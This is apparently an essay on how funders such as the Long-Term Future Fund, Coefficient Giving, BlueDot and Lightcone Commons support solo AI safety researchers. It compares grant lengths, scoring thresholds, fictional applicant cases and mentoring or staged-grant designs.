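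The professors would have given up only about $50,000 on average to make a grant last another year. A solo grantee, whose grant is also their income, would probably give up more, since Myers and Tham's model predicts that researchers care less about how long a grant lasts when they can easily get money elsewhere.

All of these scientists had employers, and most of the Hughes scientists were already very successful, so the results may not carry over to newcomers in AI safety. But if long grants encourage risk mainly among people with secure jobs, a year's salary followed by a review would give a newcomer little reason to try risky research. The LTFF's solo grants gave no more reason to. Smith's lasted six months at a time, and the largest on the 2023–2024 list paid for one year.

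The new MATS Residency offers more security, with a salary for up to two years. MATS wants its Anchor track to attract people who can't find an obvious home for their research, and doesn't want to distract them with a fixed writing schedule. But it expects them to know the field well and to have shown they can direct a research program. Applicants to the Incubation track, for entirely new agendas, need a track record and a 90-day plan with conditions for stopping or changing course. Benson-Tilsen's newcomer, who has neither, would probably not get in.

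### Do applicants know best?

Another objection is that funders shouldn't decide for researchers where they will do their best work. xccf, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this after Nuño Sempere reported in 2021 that individuals had done better than organizations among the LTFF's early grantees, which xccf thought contradicted the fund managers' doubts about independent research. xccf argued that applicants are better placed than busy grantmakers to make career decisions because they know their own psychology, their research interests and how well they would fit in at various organizations. Grantmakers also get little feedback on their choices, and people who want money from them rarely tell them they are wrong.

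Habryka rejected this description of the fund. He knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. He expected many great things to come from independent research, but thought it was a trap for some people, who could waste their abilities and have a miserable time. He saw this as a reason to think carefully about each grant.

The critic replied that graduate school was worse, because it wastes people's time in the same way but lasts 5 to 10 times as long. Habryka said he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school. But he said the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the length, because many students quit when it doesn't suit them. The critic suggested telling grantees that they could quit at any time and return the remaining money. Habryka thought the fund had done this a few times.

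Neither of them had data on solo researchers that could settle the matter.

The charge of paternalism also fits only part of Habryka's argument. A charitable fund is being paternalistic when it rejects applicants to spare them a bad experience, but not when it rejects research that it expects to achieve little, because its money is meant to benefit the world. Applicants know their own temperament better than the fund does, but the fund knows more about how earlier grantees fared. It could share that knowledge with applicants and let them decide.

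Turning someone down because they would do better at an organization makes sense only if an organization will hire them. Suppose a researcher would accomplish twice as much in a job as alone, and would do nothing useful for the field without either a job or a grant. Refusing the grant is then better for the field only if the researcher's chance of finding a job is above 50%. Five months after MATS's 2024 extension, at most about 17% of those surveyed had jobs at safety organizations. With a 17% chance, a researcher would have to be about six times as productive in a job as alone to justify the refusal. This calculation leaves out what else the fund could do with the money and the fact that a grantee can keep applying for jobs. Still, a fund can believe that researchers do much better at organizations and have good reason to pay people to work alone.

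The critic also cited a survey of scientists who had received Fast Grants, which got money to COVID-19 researchers much faster than ordinary funding did. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 78% of respondents said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked, and 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

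This is good evidence that funders' rules push scientists away from the work they would choose, but not that their own choices would produce better science, because nobody compared the results. The scientists were also established and wanted fewer restrictions on their existing funding, which is different from a newcomer wanting to work without colleagues or a mentor. The LTFF's short applications had already removed most of the burden they complained about.

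### People who don't fit a program

The LTFF took applications all year, while programs run on fixed schedules. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists September deadlines for the winter programs at MATS, LASR Labs in London and ERA in Cambridge, so someone who became free to start research in mid-November 2026 had already missed all three. The next LASR program wouldn't begin until June 2027, and the MATS Residency had stopped taking applications on October 31 and wouldn't reopen until March. AI Safety Camp was still accepting people until November 29, and a few smaller or more specialized programs were also open.

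Many programs also require people to move. ERA lasts ten weeks, LASR thirteen, and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley five months, all in person. Competition excludes many more people. According to cleverhack, the selective full-time programs accept around 3–10% of applicants, and part-time remote ones accept closer to 20%. The LTFF's rate in 2023–2024 was also about 20%.

Programs partly address this. Many help with visas and housing, and people can do SPAR while keeping a job. MATS recommends the Residency's Bridge track to experts who can't uproot their lives for a fellowship, although residents must still spend a third of their time in a MATS office. MATS advises people whose main obstacle is money or computing power to consider a grant instead. Solo grants also tend to exclude some people, such as those who have families to support or aren't known to grantmakers.

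The LTFF argued in late 2024 that it was needed to support people whose paths didn't fit the standard programs. It said that most major funders made no grants below the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that others took applications only at certain times, wanted a long track record or avoided controversial work. This somewhat overstated the gap, because Open Philanthropy was already making small career transition grants to individuals.

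But the LTFF also welcomed the growth of programs. It admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience, and thought that mentoring and a structured organization probably helped people in training a lot. Over the previous year or two, it had made fewer grants to people just starting their careers, at least partly because it believed programs were now serving them. It was giving more to people in mid-career and to those who already had some training, especially MATS participants, more than two-thirds of whom usually applied to it for funding.

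It was more worried about losing researchers who were independent of AI companies. These companies fund a large part of technical safety research through their own teams, and people who hope to work for them may be reluctant to criticize them. Moving researchers into programs could make this worse. cleverhack writes that MATS pairs people with mentors from major AI companies and often leads to jobs there, and MATS lists people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its Residency advisors.

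But a nonprofit such as Redwood Research can also employ critics of AI companies, and probably protect them better than a six-month grant would. A solo researcher who wants a job at Anthropic next year has the same reason to keep quiet as a MATS participant. The LTFF conceded that its funding was nowhere near enough to counterbalance the companies.

The fund estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work. That might support 5 to 10 people in training or changing careers and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. The fund considered those numbers the bare minimum and arguably too low. It doubted that anyone would soon replace everything it did, because many projects proposed as replacements since early 2022 had never materialized. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began in 2026 with about $1 million in total.

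## When do funders still back a researcher working alone?

Funders still support solo researchers who have already done good research or who want funding for a limited period while they move into the field. Money for a fourth or fifth year of solo work is much harder to find. The best record of how a funder chose comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. Several newer funders also make grants to individuals.

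### How the LTFF scored applications

Each application had one manager in charge, called the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which rose from 2.0 to 2.5 and then to 2.9.

If three managers had scored a solo project 5, 3 and 0, its average of 2.67 would have cleared the first two bars but not the third. A project that every manager scored 3 would have cleared all three, though the first project might have had a better chance of turning out extremely well.

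The scores were also rough. The managers mostly tried to judge whether a project should qualify for funding, not how much good it would do per dollar, so they scored carefully only when the decision was close.

For part of 2023, the fund put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure how much money it would have. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant reported emailing twice in four months without a reply, and a manager apologized. Such delays are harder on researchers who have no employer.

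### Fictional applicants, based on real ones

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants to show donors what their money would buy. Caleb Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and worked out how far down the list the fund could go with different budgets. He and Linchuan Zhang picked applications at random from each part of the list, and Zhang altered and blended them to protect the applicants' privacy. These five are the most useful for comparing solo work with other arrangements:

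| Fictional applicant | Amount | Six-month budget at which the fund would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended PhD in theoretical computer science, studying AI failures alone for a year | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Machine learning PhD, developing a new approach to interpretability for a year | $120,000 | $1 million |
| Recent machine learning master's graduate, working with a senior researcher for nine months | $75,000 | $5 million (a bar of 2.5) |
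| Computer science PhD with little to show for an earlier grant, changing subject for a year | $85,000 | $7.5 million (a bar of 2.0) |
| Junior software engineer, continuing research at a notable institution for six months | $40,000 | $10 million (lower than any past bar) |

The machine learning PhD ranked above the master's graduate despite having no mentor and costing $10,000 a month rather than about $8,300. The fund's bar of 2.9 fell within the tier that included the master's graduate, so that application could have been either funded or rejected. The software engineer at the notable institution ranked last of the five.

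A record of good research seems to have counted for more than having a supervisor. But the PhD and the master's graduate also differ in training and subject, and Parikh and Zhang left out much of what they would have known about real applicants. Because Zhang blended the cases, a detail such as the senior researcher may come from a different application than the rest. The ranking is good evidence that the fund didn't require a mentor, but it can't show how much weight the fund gave to having one.

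Zhang also said that borderline applicants were commonly students or recent graduates of top universities who had above-average ability but nothing exceptional to point to. Some had a fairly prominent mentor who was excited about the project when the fund's managers were not. Zhang thought the median application of this type would have fallen a bit below the 2.5 bar and just above the 2.0 bar.

This seems to conflict with MATS's account, in which funders usually deferred to a scholar's mentor. One possible explanation is that these mentors' endorsements were more informative, because MATS had already been highly selective and the mentors had watched the scholars work for months.

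### Close decisions

That November, the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictional cases, this time based on the most promising applications it had just turned down. One applicant asked for $50,000 for nine months of solo work on lie detectors for language models. They had two workshop papers, and an earlier, smaller grant from the fund had gone fairly well, though not in the top 5% of the previous year's results. Another asked for $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research and had written several well-received posts.

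A decent record therefore didn't guarantee a grant. Parikh added that grants just above the bar looked much like these, with no sharp drop in quality at the cutoff. A narrow rejection is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability, and it doesn't show that the fund had a rule against that kind of project.

A reader asked whether the fund ever offered such people less money. Paying 80% of a request makes a project 25% more cost-effective if the applicant does the same work, which could be enough to meet the fund's bar. Parikh said the fund made such offers fairly regularly, but that a 20% cut was often unattractive to applicants given their other options. On the $130,000 request, the cut would have been $26,000.

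In December 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published cases it had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, without saying which were which. They include requests for $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models and $40,000 for an eight-month AI governance project with mentors in an academic setting. Solo and mentored projects were both still close decisions for the fund.

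The smallest of these grants was $6,000 for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable computer programs. A grant like this lets a researcher test an idea without quitting their job.

### Career transition grants

Open Philanthropy's career transition grants, including those for independent research, had a narrower purpose and were one-off by default. Most lasted less than a year, and grants for doctorates were the main exception. A staff member thought these terms were reasonable because people knew them when they accepted.

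Oliver Habryka objected that changing careers usually takes longer than a year. He advised people to negotiate for two or three years of funding, or line up another funder for the later years, before making a big change. He also thought few organizations had the money to hire people afterward, though he gave no figures. In MATS's small survey five months after its 2024 extension, 17% of respondents had no paid work, so grantees without savings have reason to take his warning seriously.

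The program continued after the change of name and is listed as an open call in Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding*. Under the terms in *Career Development and Transition Funding*, applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks. A recent physics PhD could ask for six months to study machine learning and try interpretability projects, and a professor could ask for a year's sabbatical. For several weeks from May 2026, BlueDot Impact, the course provider, helped evaluate applications, but Coefficient Giving made the final decisions.

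The terms set no maximum grant length, but they make it hard to combine a grant with other support. Coefficient Giving may turn down good applicants who can get equivalent money elsewhere. Grantees must also report any other income, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length.

Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients, and none of them used the money to become a long-term independent researcher. Bryce Cai planned to spend three to six months on introductory technical projects but instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, which then hired him. He estimated that his move into the field would have taken several months longer without the grant. Cecil Abungu received two grants, one to spend a year moving from constitutional law into AI governance and another for a doctorate at Cambridge, so a second grant is possible when it pays for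 a new step. The funder picked these profiles as success stories, so they illustrate the results it hopes for but aren't evidence of how its grants usually turn out.

### What can a solo researcher apply for now?

BlueDot now makes many more grants to individuals than the LTFF did. BlueDot's *Grants* reports 84 career transition grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000, and 1,359 Rapid Grants totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders, BlueDot began making grants in 2026 and was expected to give about $4 million that year. By comparison, the LTFF paid out $5.4 million in the eleven months to March 2024.

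Individuals as a whole may therefore be getting more money than in 2023, some of it from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of BlueDot. It is unclear how much of it pays for solo research, since BlueDot's totals include biosecurity, policy work and events. A $3,200 grant also won't support anyone for long.

The main options in late 2026 are:

| Source | Support | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Testing an idea or running a small project |
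| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | A full-time move into the field |
| Coefficient Giving career transition grants | Depends on the plan | Study, exploration or a change of career |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | A new project |
| Lightcone Commons | Depends on the funders | Almost any project that a participating funder likes |
| Manifund | About $26,000 on average in 2025 | People willing to make their proposals public |
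| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in computing credits | Experiments on models with public weights |

Most of these grants pay people to start something. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF's successor, describes all its grants as early-stage funding, so a researcher in the fourth year of a solo program would have to present the next year as a new project. Coefficient Giving's other open AI calls are mainly for founders, programs and events. Individuals can apply for its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, but that call is not primarily for direct research. Coefficient Giving also says it rarely funds unsolicited proposals.

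Lightcone Commons is more open to established solo researchers. Funders and the evaluators they trust each rank the projects they would fund, and split the cost when they want to support the same one. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka said he planned a round every three months and promised that no participant could block another's grant. A researcher with one enthusiastic funder could still get a grant even if the others thought the work was a waste of time, whereas the LTFF's averaging might have ruled them out. But the researcher still needs that one funder and may wait three months for a decision.

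Computing credits help a different group, researchers who run experiments and can cover their living costs with savings, a job or another grant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for training and adapting models. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later training and ways to predict when a model will start gaming its reward. The maximum grant is about three times the computing budget for a technical fellow in MATS's winter program.

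### Adding guidance to a solo grant

Funders can also fund someone to work alone while providing some of the support a program or host would. BlueDot's larger grants come with a point of contact at BlueDot. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* says grantees send brief weekly updates on what they produced and learned, and have regular conversations about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. The contact's role is closer to that of a MATS research manager than a mentor. The contact can notice that someone is stuck but may not know enough about the research to say why.

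Even light contact takes up staff time. If all 84 grantees were working at once and each needed half an hour a week, BlueDot would need a full-time employee just to talk to them. A funder could instead pay an outside researcher to advise a grantee for an hour every two weeks. Over six months, those 13 hours would cost about $2,000 at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, or 6% of the LTFF's average solo grant. Finding a good researcher with that much spare time is harder than covering the fee.

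Splitting a grant into stages lets a funder try more people. Suppose a fund has $900,000 and six months of support costs $30,000 per person. It could fund 15 people for a full year, or fund 20 people for six months and renew the best ten. Both plans buy 180 months of research, but the second lets the fund try five more people and give the extra time to those who did well. This works better only if six months is long enough to tell who is promising. Staging also leaves grantees unsure of their income after the first six months, which gives them a reason to choose safe projects.

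BlueDot agrees on the amount, the length and any milestones at the start, so researchers can plan for the whole grant period. Grantees who find a full-time job return what is left, which keeps BlueDot from paying for months they don't need. Someone who gets $60,000 for a year and is hired after four months would return about $40,000.

A paid desk is the simplest thing to add to a solo grant. Six months at LISA would increase an average LTFF solo grant by roughly a tenth. A desk suits a researcher who already has a sensible plan and mainly lacks colleagues. It may not suit the fictional theorist in the first table, whose year of work cost only $55,000 partly because they lived somewhere cheap.

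Short trials are now easy to get. BlueDot decides on Rapid Grants in about five days on average, pays them as a lump sum, and lets people use them to explore. The results could support an application for one of BlueDot's larger grants, which require evidence of recent work. Meridian's accelerator week can also lead to one of its residencies.

Lightcone Commons lets funders give chosen grantmakers a budget for immediate grants. If a grantmaker gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the same project $60,000, the first $10,000 goes back to the grantmaker's budget and the researcher gets the other $50,000. If the round awards nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000 and the grantmaker's budget is usually not repaid. So a grantmaker who believes in an unknown researcher can fund them without waiting for the next round.

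Trials favor research that produces results quickly. Someone testing a lie detector may have a convincing chart after six weeks. In the same time, a researcher trying to define what it means for an AI system to have goals may have only failed attempts to show, even if the work is going well. A funder would have to rely more on that researcher's past work and references, as the LTFF did with its highly recommended theorist.
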